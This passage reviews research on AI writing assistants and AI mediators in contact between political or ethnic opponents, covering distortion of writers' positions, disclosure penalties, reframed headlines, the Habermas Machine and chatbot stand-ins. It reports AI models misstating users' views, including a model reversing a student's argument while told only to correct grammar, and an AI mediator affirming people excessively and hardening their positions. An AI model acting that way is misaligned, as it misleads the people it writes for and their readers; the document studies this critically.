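Suppose Dana's support for stricter gun laws is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Cole assumes that people like her are at 85. Her own words might bring his estimate of her down to 70. If AI raised that estimate by 4.5 points, he would put her at 74.5. In this invented example, AI-assisted contact still helps him understand her, but it corrects 10.5 of his 15 points of error, 30 per cent less than direct contact would. If Cole had begun with an accurate estimate, the AI would have introduced an error.

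The friendlier tone may not compensate for this. Cole could rate Dana more warmly on a feeling thermometer and still see less room for compromise, because he now thinks her side wants more than he had thought. He may also take an extreme position more seriously when Dana states it calmly, since he could blame an outburst on temper.

An AI may be able to make a writer seem more extreme without changing what she proposes. In Röttger and colleagues' data, readers who found a writer more extreme also tended to find her more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52). If a writer types "I suppose checks should probably be a bit stricter" and an assistant shortens it to "Background checks should be stricter", the policy stays the same but the doubt disappears. An opponent's doubt is useful because it shows that the other side includes people who are undecided or could be persuaded.

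In another experiment, heavy use of AI made writing more neutral. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Some could use GPT-4o mini as they wished, and about half of them relied on it heavily. These heavy users were 69 per cent more likely than people without AI to write an essay that took neither side.

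The two results are compatible. Röttger and colleagues gave the model each writer's position, while people answering a question about happiness could let the model write a balanced essay. The heavy users also chose to rely on AI, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with. An argument about gun control is closer to the first study because both sides already have positions. But both studies suggest that an assistant can change the position its user appears to hold.

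That can happen even when someone asks for very little help. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars. One student had argued that America might not be ready because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, instructed to correct only the grammar, returned a sentence saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

### When everyone sounds alike

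AI also made writers harder to tell apart. Röttger and colleagues found that on 22 of the 29 questions, readers' impressions varied less between writers when they used AI than when the same people wrote unaided. This is partly because AI changed weak writing most. Writers whose unaided paragraphs had seemed among the least confident gained 18.3 points for confidence, while those who had already seemed very confident gained 2.6.

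AI assistance could reduce the benefit of meeting several members of another group, as the Hindus with six Muslim partners did in the experiment by Lowe and his co-authors. A person learns more from six opponents than from one because the six differ from one another. If an assistant gives all six the same confident, friendly manner, the sixth message adds little to the first.

AI revision can also remove personal detail. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked models for a general revision of student essays, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent. They also used more statistical and logical arguments, whereas people had drawn more on their own experience. These changes may make an essay more persuasive to a newspaper's readers. But in contact between opposing groups, an account of how a shooting or a burglary affected someone may help more than a statistic, since empathy seems to explain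 more of contact's benefit than knowledge does.

Newer models have the same tendency. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 personal stories. Prompts that told the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes smaller but mostly left their direction the same. These prompts were better at stopping the models from adding flourishes than from removing contractions and first-person words.

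### Warnings, instructions and reward models

Röttger and colleagues asked writers to rate, from 0 to 100, how acceptable they would find each kind of distortion. Writers welcomed help that made them seem clearer (80.8) but generally disliked seeming more extreme (35.0). Because writers still approved paragraphs that made them seem more extreme, the researchers tried three ways to prevent this.

The first was a warning about what AI tends to do, such as making writers' political opinions seem more extreme. In a study of 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a warning like this before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it. This is a problem for any system that relies on Dana to check her assistant's work, because she can compare the suggestion with what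 she meant to say but can't see the impression it will make on Cole.

The second was an instruction to the model. The researchers added 113 words to the prompt, which explained the problem and told the model not to distort the writer's position. The increase in apparent extremity was 7.4 points without the instruction and 6.2 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. (Both figures exceed the 4.5 points of the main study because this one used only lists of reasons as input, where the effect had been strongest.)

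The third used reward models, which are programs trained to predict how people will rate a text. The AI wrote several versions of each paragraph. One reward model predicted how extreme readers would find each version, and another used the writer's list of reasons to predict how extreme her own paragraph would have seemed. The system multiplied the gap between the two predictions by 0.688 if the AI's version seemed more extreme than the writer's and by 0.448 if it seemed more moderate, because more writers objected to looking extreme than to looking moderate. It then chose the version with the smallest result.

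Suppose the system predicts that readers would put Dana's own paragraph at 70, which is 20 points from the middle of the scale, and would put one AI version at 74 and another at 65. The first is 4 points too extreme and scores 4 × 0.688 = 2.75, while the second is 5 points too moderate and scores 5 × 0.448 = 2.24. The system chooses the second because its score is lower, although it is slightly further from her real position.

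This method cut the increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's paragraph to their own fell from 58.9 to 48.8 per cent. The chosen paragraphs made writers seem less extreme partly because they gave a smaller boost to the confidence, clarity and apparent knowledge that writers liked. A company that sells writing assistants therefore has a commercial reason to leave the distortion in, because its customers prefer the distorted text and other people have to interpret it.

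### Trust that the writers did not earn

Two final studies, both with new readers, tested whether distortion affects what readers do and believe. In the first, 802 people played a trust game. Each had 20 pence per round and could give any of it to a paragraph's writer, who would supposedly receive three times that amount and decide how much to return. Readers gave 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI. In the second study, with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further towards the writer's position on a 100-point scale than unassisted paragraphs did.

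Both advantages were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions most. Where it had changed them little, readers gave 0.58 pence more, and the AI paragraphs were no more persuasive than the unassisted ones. Where it had changed them a lot, the advantages were 2.49 pence and 2.87 points. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion itself produces the trust and persuasion. But they selected pairs of paragraphs in which distortion was already high or low, rather than assigning it at random. AI distorts weak writing most, so the high-distortion pairs probably included more poor originals that almost any competent editor could have made more persuasive.

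Readers in the game trusted AI-assisted writers more, but the game did not test whether those writers deserved more trust. The researchers paid every reader at a fixed rate, so no writer decided how much to return.

The whole project also differs from contact because the writers addressed nobody in particular and never received a reply. In a real conversation, readers can ask what someone means. Cole might learn within two messages that Dana is less certain than she seemed, unless the assistant writes her answer too.

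### What suspicion costs

The readers in these studies had no reason to think about AI. When people do think about it, they judge the same kind of help much more harshly.

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, observed both the benefit and the suspicion in one experiment. They had 219 pairs discuss a policy issue in a messaging app and randomly assigned whether each person could use "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that Google offered in its email service. Smart replies made up 14.3 per cent of all messages in the experiment.

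The researchers used the random assignment of smart replies to estimate their effect, because people who used many smart replies might differ in friendliness from people who used few. Having smart replies could affect a partner's ratings only if the person sent some, so any difference in ratings between people whose partners had smart replies and people whose partners did not must come from that use. By this estimate, people whose partners used more smart replies rated them as more cooperative and felt closer to them.

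After the chat, the researchers explained what smart replies were and asked people how often their partner had used them. The more people thought their partner had used them, the less cooperative they rated that partner and the less close they felt, even after accounting for actual use. Their guesses were poor, with a correlation of 0.22 between suspected and actual use, so some people were probably judged less favorably for AI they had never used. This part of the result is correlational, though, and people may have suspected AI because they found their partner cold.

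In a second experiment, with 291 pairs, conversations were more negative when the smart replies were negative than when they were positive (*d* = 0.35). Neither experiment required the pairs to disagree, so the results show how people judge a stranger's use of AI. Members of opposing groups may be quicker to suspect a trick.

Jakesch and colleagues found a similar penalty in 2019 with profiles from the home-rental site Airbnb. According to *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, participants trusted hosts less when they knew that the hosts had used AI to write their profiles, and suspicion alone lowered their opinion. Jakesch and colleagues called this the "replicant effect". *Social Media Clones* (2025) mentions another study in which people trusted email writers less after learning that AI had been involved.

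### What disclosure costs

Zhu and Molnar measured how much worse readers rate a sender when they are certain that AI wrote the message. They showed 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a friend or an application to work as a nanny. ChatGPT had written all the emails. The researchers told one group that Alex had written the message word by word, another that AI had generated all of it, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten qualities, such as sincerity and intelligence, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score.

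People who believed that Alex had written the email gave an average score of 0.39, while those who knew AI had generated the same text gave −0.94, a very large difference (*d* = 1.69). People who heard nothing about AI gave 0.43, about the same as the first group. In The Conversation, Molnar reports that frequent users of AI were no more suspicious than others when nobody mentioned AI, both in this experiment and in a later one (more than 1,300 participants in total).

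People who knew that the message could be either gave 0.13. Zhu and Molnar treat this as a weighted average of the two certain cases:

*impression when uncertain* = *p* × (−0.94) + (1 − *p*) × 0.39,

where *p* is the reader's estimate of the chance that AI wrote the message. A score of 0.13 implies that *p* is about 19 per cent. In fact, 46 per cent of the participants said they had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks, though this does not mean that AI wrote 46 per cent of messages.

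Readers may have become more suspicious since the experiment in November 2024. If they thought that half of all messages came from AI, the formula suggests that the score would fall to about −0.28. People who wrote every word themselves would get this score too, because readers could not tell which messages came from AI.

These figures probably overstate the penalty for someone in Dana's position. Alex sent an email written entirely by AI, while Dana wrote a message and approved a revision. Zhu and Molnar describe an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people thought an apology was less sincere if AI had helped to write it, but the effect was smaller if the AI had only translated it or corrected the grammar.

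A label can make the sender of a kind message seem less warm, but it may do little to soften an unkind one. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues asked 280 people to imagine receiving a message from a friend called John. Some versions carried a note that AI had helped with parts of it. The note lowered the rating of John's warmth from 5.83 to 4.75 on a seven-point scale after an apology, and from 5.59 to 4.76 after a thank-you. When John blamed or boasted, the note raised his ratings slightly, but the difference could be due to chance. Few people thought that using AI showed bad character. Most often they supposed that John had needed help to find the words.

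Khadpe and colleagues conclude that readers treat an AI-assisted message, whether kind or unkind, as weaker evidence of what its sender is like. This supports the argument that AI makes civility less informative. The evidence is much stronger for kind messages, so an AI label would reduce the credit Dana gets for restating Cole's concerns but might do little to soften an insult.

Disclosing AI use lowers trust in many other settings. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people consistently had less trust in individuals and organisations that disclosed using AI, apparently because they thought using it was less legitimate. The decline was smaller among people who viewed AI favourably.

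Hiding AI use is also risky. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 people that used AI-generated public health messages. Readers who learned at the start that AI had written the messages found them less credible and remembered 17 per cent less of them, but trusted the institution as much as before. Readers who learned it afterwards thought the source much less trustworthy. If the same holds between political opponents, hidden AI assistance may improve a conversation until someone discovers it, and the discovery could confirm the suspicion that the other side was never sincere.

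People may accept AI help more readily if they know how much the sender contributed. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 18 people in Pakistani education for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* and found that participants took a teacher's disclosure of AI use as a sign of whether the teacher had checked the work. The label "Dana wrote this and accepted a suggested rewording" might therefore harm Cole's opinion of Dana less than one that said only that AI was involved, and it would also be more accurate.

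The penalty for using AI may not cancel the benefit when everyone has the same help, as in Huq and colleagues' group experiment. Alex and John, in contrast, used AI for messages to people who apparently did not use it.

### Softened headlines and what the other side reads

Newspapers and broadcasters could use AI to reword what they publish so that their political opponents will read it. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) tested this with ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. The researchers chose the ten that a separate group of conservatives had trusted least from a set of twenty.

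In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotional words with milder ones and left the rest of the sentence alone. For example, it changed a headline that called one of President Trump's policies an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act to call it a "criticism" instead. The 176 conservatives who took part saw some headlines in the original version and some in the softened one. They did not find the softened headlines less biased, more trustworthy or more complete, and the softening did not make them more willing to consider the writer's perspective.

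In the second experiment, o3-mini could rephrase whole sentences in a style that suited conservatives. For example, it replaced a statement that the policy was a licence to discriminate with the phrase "viewed as permitting discrimination". Among 176 conservatives, trust in the headlines rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Conservatives also thought the headlines less biased and somewhat more complete. The 172 liberals also trusted the new headlines slightly more (0.16 points). Across both groups, readers became a little more open to the writer's perspective.

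Reframing seems to do more than swapping words, although Feroz and Kunst tested the two methods three months apart on different people. But "viewed as permitting" makes a weaker claim than the original headline, because it reports only that somebody holds an opinion that the columnist had asserted as her own. Other conservatives who compared the old and new headlines saw a change in the factual claims in 24 per cent of judgments after the word swaps and 38 per cent after the reframing. Readers may therefore have given some of the extra trust to a more cautious statement that the columnist had not made.

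Feroz and Kunst also asked six AI models, including o3-mini and GPT-5, to answer as if they were the participants, with the same age, sex, race and political attitudes. In the first experiment, all six predicted that the word swaps would improve every measure, but the swaps had improved none. In the second, the models correctly predicted the general direction of the effects for conservatives but overestimated several of them. Three models wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly.

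All six models also wrongly predicted that reframing would work better on people who identified strongly with their political side. Among the human participants, strength of identification made no difference, but people with less trust in the media responded more. A company that tested its writing assistant only on simulated opponents could therefore release one that changes what its users say without making real opponents any more willing to listen.

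## Experiments with an AI mediator between the two sides

When an assistant rewords Dana's message, Cole still receives a message from Dana. With the Habermas Machine, he would receive only a statement drafted for the whole group. Other AI mediators join a conversation in which opponents write to each other directly. Research on the Habermas Machine mostly measures agreement on an issue, while studies of mediators in live conversations measure prejudice, anxiety and anger, which are closer to what contact research usually studies.

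### From private opinions to a group statement

The Habermas Machine drafts perhaps 32 statements of common ground, each combining the members' private opinions in a different way. Before the members see any drafts, a second model, the reward model, predicts how much each member would agree with each one. The machine then uses these predictions to rank the drafts for each member.

The machine then uses the rankings to simulate an election under a rule such as the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. A draft wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others. Suppose five people disagree about lowering the voting age to 16, and one draft supports the change, one opposes it and one proposes a trial in local elections. Two members support the change, two oppose it, and all four rank the trial second. If the fifth member likes the trial best, the trial beats each of the other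 drafts by three votes to two. If the fifth member supports the change and ranks the trial second, the draft supporting the change wins by three to two, although two members like it least.

The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The machine revises it, the members vote again, and they then choose between the first winner and the revised one. Each question takes about 15 minutes, and the members interact only with the machine.

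The experiments in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those written by people acting as mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that just over 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements, a modest advantage in quality given that 50 per cent would mean no preference. The AI also produced its statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. The revised statements won more approval than the first ones, even after the researchers accounted for the extra time and effort that members had spent on them.

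The simulated election contributed more to this approval than the drafting did. The designers trained the reward model on earlier participants' rankings, and it predicted people's rankings better than a much larger general-purpose model did, even though it ran on Chinchilla, a language model that was already small and dated. The machine is therefore mainly good at predicting which wording each member will accept.

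### Agreement on an issue and regard for opponents

Groups that used the machine became less divided on the issue, while people who only shared their opinions with others did not. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes this as a comparison with "unmediated discussions", but the people who shared opinions did not discuss them. The experiment shows that the machine's statements, or the work of ranking and criticising them, moved people more than exposure to other opinions did. It does not show whether five people who argued for 15 minutes would have moved further.

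Reducing division on an issue is also different from the usual aim of contact, because two people can come to agree about the voting age and still despise each other's party. In their gun-policy experiment, Argyle and colleagues welcomed an increase in respect without extra persuasion, whereas in the Habermas Machine study, changes of mind counted as a success.

Several of those designers reassess the system in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* They call the procedure caucus mediation, after the practice in which a mediator sees each side separately. People may be more honest when no opponent is listening, and no one has to learn who held which view. But it may be hard to build trust, empathy and reciprocity this way. The designers consider this a more serious loss when a group is trying to end a conflict than when it only has to agree on the text of a document. They add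 that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust one another.

Hata and colleagues draw on contact theory to argue that a neutral mediator does little for empathy or perspective taking when it merges everyone's views, because people don't encounter the other side's perspective directly. The mediator could still lower anxiety during the exercise, since members write to a program that will not judge them. But they don't learn that a conversation with an opponent can go tolerably well.

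In surveys after the experiments, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and liked the process. They usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pressured to adopt a view. These answers fit the idea that contact can reduce prejudice by increasing knowledge. But they are about the exercise, so they can't show what participants thought of the people whose opinions the AI had combined with theirs.

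Automation does not require this separation. The designers cite a study by Gelauff and colleagues of Stanford University's online platform for deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens receives information about an issue and discusses it in small groups. On this platform, an automated moderator runs video discussions in which participants speak directly to each other. Participants rated these discussions about as highly as ones with human moderators, including on the statement "I learned a lot about people very different from me".

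### Where the designers would use it

The designers present the machine's statements as proposals that people can criticise, amend or reject, and they don't want it to make binding policy. A human mediator could use it to write first drafts. The designers also suggest using it in school boards, neighbourhood associations and universities, where members have to settle on a text and often vote on it. More speculatively, they mention parties negotiating the wording of a law or governments negotiating a treaty.

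Their strongest argument concerns scale. A mediator can reconcile the views of five people, but hardly those of a thousand. The designers imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. Most people affected by a local decision never attend a meeting about it, so for them the alternative to an AI-mediated exchange may be no exchange at all. (The residents would still have to read, write and come back, which is why Low and colleagues built agents that take part in people's absence.)

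Mistakes are also harder to catch at scale. Five people can see whether a statement reflects what they wrote, but nobody can easily check whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions includes views that no resident held. The statements may also become bland, because vague sentences offend few people. The reward model may wrongly predict the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain themselves, and the simulated election would then miscount their votes. The designers suggest showing members the machine's predictions about them so that they can correct them. They also worry that people who understand the system will misstate their opinions to sway the result, and they don't know whether members would act in good faith if a real decision depended on it.

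Some people may refuse to take part. Sharoff describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The respondents had not seen any output from such a system, so experience might change their minds. But if sceptics stay away, the group that reaches agreement will no longer represent the public.

### Whether a search for agreement displaces argument

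Political philosophers have criticised the machine for the theory of democracy behind it. Palomo Hernández (2025) examines it in the most detail in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*. He notes that members only write twice and rank twice, always alone. No member has to defend a position against someone who rejects it. The procedure also always returns a statement, so it can't end with a finding that the two sides can't be reconciled.

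Palomo Hernández thinks the designers misread Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher after whom they named their AI mediator. They credit Habermas with the idea that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. According to Palomo Hernández, Habermas asks only that people enter a discussion open to agreement, and even calls consensus "unattainable". In this reading, the exchange of reasons makes the result legitimate, even if it ends in disagreement, and people can always reopen it.

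Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, raises related doubts about what kind of agreement such a system produces, whose moral views it includes and how it affects people's autonomy. In Zaghouani's summary, Volpe argues that deliberation requires people to be able to contest how others represent them. Zaghouani also summarises Oleart and Palomo Hernández's critique that treating participation as a technical problem takes the politics out of it and replaces political action with polished text. A commentary in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, accepts the statistical findings but criticises the underlying idea of deliberation as too simple.

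Some of these criticisms are weaker than others. Palomo Hernández objects that the machine picks the statement with the highest total predicted agreement, but this description comes from a 2022 predecessor. The later version uses ranked voting, which does not add up how strongly people feel. He also objects that an AI wrote the discussion questions from the designers' examples, and that the designers then removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Removing them limits what the experiments can show about the most heated disputes, but he concedes that a group could bring its own question.

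His deeper objection is that the machine takes people's preferences as given and searches for a text that satisfies them, when deliberation is meant to let people work out what they should want. The evidence on convergence counts partly against this, since members often changed their views. But they did so after reading a program's synthesis, and never had to answer an opponent. People who come round to a well-worded compromise may find it harder to say what persuaded them than people who gave way to a particular argument.

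The machine's search for agreement does not appear to have silenced minorities. The designers measured how much each side's opinions influenced the statements. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave the minority more weight than its share of the group. In the voting-age group with three supporters and two opponents, the opponents' critiques would therefore probably have a clear influence on the final statement. The voting rule can protect the minority further. In the 2022 work, the designers also tried a rule that considers only the most dissatisfied member, and this rule would have chosen the trial in local elections.

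Sharoff notes that support tended to rise more for majority positions than for minority ones, even though the revised statements included the minority's critiques. The mediator's designers found no statistical link between bias in the statements and changes in members' beliefs, so slanted wording doesn't seem to be the cause. The majority may have had better reasons, or the dissenters may have given way once they saw that they were outnumbered. The same shift could happen in a face-to-face argument, and without a comparison group that argued directly, nobody can tell whether the mediator makes it more or less likely.

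The designers tested a version of the procedure that can't end in disagreement, but they could change it. They suggest that the machine could report where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which would give members an agenda for their next discussion. Pol.is, an older platform, already maps disagreement. Participants vote on one another's short statements, and software groups people who vote alike, so everyone can see where the groups differ. Zaghouani proposes that every AI-written synthesis include a "tension" line that names the unresolved conflict. Members could also trace each clause to the opinions behind it and challenge any clause that misrepresents them. This design still needs to be tested in an experiment.

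Such reports might be more useful to opponents than a consensus. Cole could learn that he and Dana both accept checks on gun sales at shops but disagree about private sales, which would correct any exaggerated idea he has of how far apart they are. But such a report doesn't answer the objection that Palomo Hernández shares with Hata and colleagues, since Cole would still have no exchange with Dana.

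### An AI facilitator in Afghanistan

*E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which members of different ethnic groups communicated directly with each other. The trial ran in May and June 2022, less than a year after the Taliban returned to power. It had 32 groups of four, each with two Pashtuns and two Tajiks or Hazaras. The groups first spent two hours in a text discussion, writing a proposal on what should happen to Afghanistan's frozen assets. They then had three days to draft a policy for improving informal settlements. Participants were anonymous, but each name showed the person's ethnicity.

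A chatbot labelled "AI facilitator" took part in 24 of the groups. Unlike the large language models in later studies, it followed fixed rules. It sorted each post into issues, ideas, and arguments for or against, and prompted the group for whatever was missing. If someone suggested cultural exchange programmes, it might post, "What are the merits of this idea?" It posted about once for every three posts by participants. It never altered anyone's words, so it could not introduce the distortions that AI writing assistants cause.

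The researchers measured prejudice by asking people what closest relationship they would accept with a member of the other group, from marriage (1) to exclusion from the country (7). They measured anxiety by asking people to rate from 1 to 5 how nervous or defensive they would feel as the only member of their own group in a discussion.

| Average score | With AI facilitator (96 people) | Without (32 people) |
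|---|---|---|
| Prejudice before | 3.04 | 2.50 |
| Prejudice after two hours | 2.94 | 2.84 |
| Prejudice after the three-day discussion | 2.78 | 3.00 |
| Anxiety before | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Anxiety after two hours | 1.22 | 1.24 |
| Anxiety after the three-day discussion | 1.17 | 1.20 |

Prejudice fell in the facilitated groups and rose in the others, and the two trends differed significantly (p = 0.012). Anxiety fell only in the facilitated groups (p = 0.040 for the difference in trends). The comparison groups had direct contact by text, so this is one of the few experiments that compare conversations with and without an AI mediator. The facilitator appears to have improved on direct contact.

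The result is fragile because the comparison groups began 0.54 points less prejudiced, a gap about twice the improvement in the facilitated groups. If chance had put unusually tolerant people into the comparison groups, their later answers would probably have drifted back towards the average, and the table would look much the same even if the facilitator had no effect. The initial gap could be due to chance (p = 0.070), but that does not rule out such a drift. Anxiety started so close to the bottom of its scale that it had little room to fall.

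The analysis also treats the 128 people as independent, although people who talk for hours in a group of four influence one another. Only eight groups lacked a facilitator. The researchers did not register their plan in advance because they were unsure whether they could work under the Taliban. They chose English speakers aged 23 to 37 with university degrees, partly so that members would meet as equals. Afghans with less education or no shared language might have had a different experience.

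If the facilitator did help, it may have been by getting people to talk more. Participants in facilitated groups contributed about 26 ideas each in the three-day discussion, compared with 20 in groups without a facilitator, and wrote about 1,900 words, compared with 1,500. Whether the chatbot prompted for issues, ideas or everything made no detectable difference. Sahab and colleagues also suggest that it acted as a neutral authority, which would provide some of the institutional support in Allport's theory. A trusted human facilitator might do the same or better, but the trial did not include one. The team says in *Unveiling the Power of AI* that it still plans to make that comparison.

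### Calming an angry dispute

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, compared an AI mediator with human ones in a quarrel that tends to turn nasty. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believes the wrong one arrived and wants a refund. The seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. The two argue by text over the refund, the reviews and who should apologise. After eight messages, either can propose a deal or walk away.

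All 164 participants played the seller; 55 had an AI mediator, 50 had a human one and 59 had none. The human mediators were other online workers without professional training, who read nearly the same instructions as the AI. After each message, a small model rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10, and a score above 7 prompted a larger model, GPT-5, to write to both sides. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side cared about most.

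Another model, GPT-4.1, rated the emotion in the seller's messages just before and just after each intervention. With the AI mediator, negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.3 standard deviations. It did not fall significantly with human mediators. Because tempers may cool by themselves after a peak, Hale and Gratch also marked the points in the chats without a mediator where the AI would have stepped in, and found no significant fall there either. GPT-4.1's scores for anger matched human judgments moderately well (a correlation of 0.58), but its scores for sadness and fear, which also count as negative emotion, hardly matched them.

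There is little evidence that calmer disputes ended in better deals. Mediators try to find joint gains, which are possible when the two sides care about different things. Suppose a buyer and a seller each divide 100 points among the outcomes they want. The buyer gives 57 to a refund, 16 to the removal of the seller's review, 14 to keeping his own review up and 13 to an apology. The seller gives 60 to the removal of the buyer's review, 20 to avoiding a refund, 10 to keeping her own review up and 10 to an apology. If they split the refund and leave both reviews up, the buyer gets 42.5 points and the seller 20. If the seller pays in full and both reviews come down, the buyer gets 73 and the seller 60.

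The AI proposed trades like this at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. When the two sides' priorities differed most, joint gains seemed larger with the AI mediator than with a human one, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.056). About 47 per cent of disputes with the AI mediator ended with someone walking away, compared with 54 per cent without a mediator and 58 per cent with a human one, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about 340 disputes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between the AI and human mediators.

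GPT-4o always played the buyer. Hale and Gratch chose this so that every seller would face an angry opponent, since many human buyers in earlier versions of the game never got angry. As a result, the experiment can't show whether a mediator calms two people who provoke each other, or how a human buyer would have felt. The sellers were also playing a part in a purchase dispute. They had no history with buyers as a group, and there was no outgroup for better feelings to spread to. Hale and Gratch compared the AI with novice mediators, so its advantage may not hold against trained ones.

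Trained mediators might not share the aim of reducing angry language. Hale and Gratch cite a survey of professional mediators in which most said they promote the free expression of emotion, and other research on mediation treats emotion as the way to discover which values a conflict threatens. A drop in angry words could mean that the sellers felt better, or only that they had stopped showing how they felt. Hiding feelings hardly matters in a quarrel over a jersey, because both sides know what is at stake, but it could conceal a serious grievance in a dispute over guns or ethnic discrimination.

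A mediator who meets each side alone can cause a different problem by agreeing with people too readily. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) had 38 students prepare for an imaginary dispute with roommates over chores, noise and guests. Each student talked for about ten minutes with either a professional mediator or an AI. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose about equally in both groups, but 36.6 per cent of the AI's messages contained affirming remarks, compared with 18.9 per cent of the professionals'. After the conversation, students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (by 0.20 points on a five-point scale), while those who had talked to a professional rated them as less important (by 0.36).

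Bergen and Kraus read this as a sign that the AI hardened people's positions, though the groups were small and the students never negotiated. Neither kind of mediator made students feel much more ready to see the matter from their roommates' point of view. In a second study, Bergen and Kraus told the AI to challenge vague answers and ask questions such as "What if your roommate sees this completely differently?" The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8 per cent, close to the professionals' rate.

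## Experiments in which a chatbot stands in for the other side

A mediator passes something between Dana and Cole, even if only a summary. If Cole instead talks to a chatbot that plays a supporter of gun control, Dana takes no part, and nobody on her side learns anything about him. Hermann, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025), in *Reducing prejudice with counter‐stereotypical AI*, called such encounters "synthetic" intergroup contact and proposed bots that deliberately contradict the stereotype of the group they represent. Puntoni then worked with Lira Luttges and colleagues to test a simpler idea in five preregistered studies with 3,960 American partisans. They reasoned that if people have an exaggerated picture of their opponents, even a bot that plays an ordinary opponent should surprise them.

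### The price of avoiding an opponent

People can benefit from a stand-in only if they agree to talk to it. The first study measured how reluctant 608 Democrats and Republicans were to talk to the other side by having them choose between a three-minute conversation about immigration and writing about their own death. Half would talk to a live member of the other party, and the rest to an AI that played one. The writing task started at ten minutes, and a program adjusted it in ever smaller steps to find the length at which the participant disliked both options equally. (The researchers write that the task grew longer each time someone chose the conversation, but this is probably a mistake, because it would move the task away from that length.) Participants had to carry out their last choice, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

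The average balance points, 9.65 minutes for a human opponent and 5.06 for the AI, overstate the difference for most people. The medians were 3.38 and 3.00 minutes, a gap of 23 seconds. Most of the difference in the averages comes from a minority who strongly want to avoid a human opponent. Experiments with human partners probably lose many of these people before the conversation starts, so a chatbot might reach some of them.

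Their fears seem overdone, since Lira Luttges and colleagues found no insults, profanity or name-calling in the human conversations that took place. In one, a Republican who supported legal immigration confided that this was unpopular with other Republicans, and the Democrat described similar doubts about Democrats. But participants whose last choice was the writing task never had such a conversation, so the transcripts leave out the most reluctant people.

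### A caricature that corrects worse caricatures

In the second study, 500 partisans rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with six statements about buying and living in an environmentally friendly way. They also guessed how a typical supporter of the other party would answer. The researchers then gave the same statements to the bots, which ran on GPT-4o, and averaged the possible answers, weighting each by how likely the model was to give it.

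| Agreement with green consumption (1 to 5) | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Their own answers | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| The other party's guess | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| The bot that represented them | 3.08 | 4.58 |

Democrats thought the average Republican opposed green consumption, but the average Republican mildly supports it. Republicans judged Democrats' views much more accurately. The chatbots standing in for Democrats and Republicans were both more extreme than the people they represented, perhaps because the models learned about politics from the internet.

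Each participant then spent ten minutes learning from the opposing party's bot about that party's views on environmental policy. The average Democrat's error in guessing those views fell from 1.68 points to 1.05, and the average Republican's fell from 0.70 to 0.54. Lira Luttges and colleagues explain that a guide can help without being right, as long as it is less wrong than the learner.

That plainly fits the Democrats. It also fits most Republicans, even though the Democratic bot was 0.43 points too extreme and the Republicans' average guess was off by only 0.19. That average error is small because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A typical individual Republican was off by 0.70 points, so the bot was still more accurate than most of them. The same reasoning implies that a bot like this would mislead someone who already had an accurate idea of the other side. The researchers point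 out that calibrating bots against survey data should avoid this problem.

Warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 points on the feeling thermometer, from 29.3 to 33.7 (*d* = 0.37). Nearly half of the participants raised their rating, and most of the others did not change theirs. Participants' ratings of their own party fell by only about one point, so the decline in affective polarization came mostly from warmer views of the other party. The study had no comparison group, and participants who had just been told to learn about the other party may have guessed the purpose of the second questionnaire.

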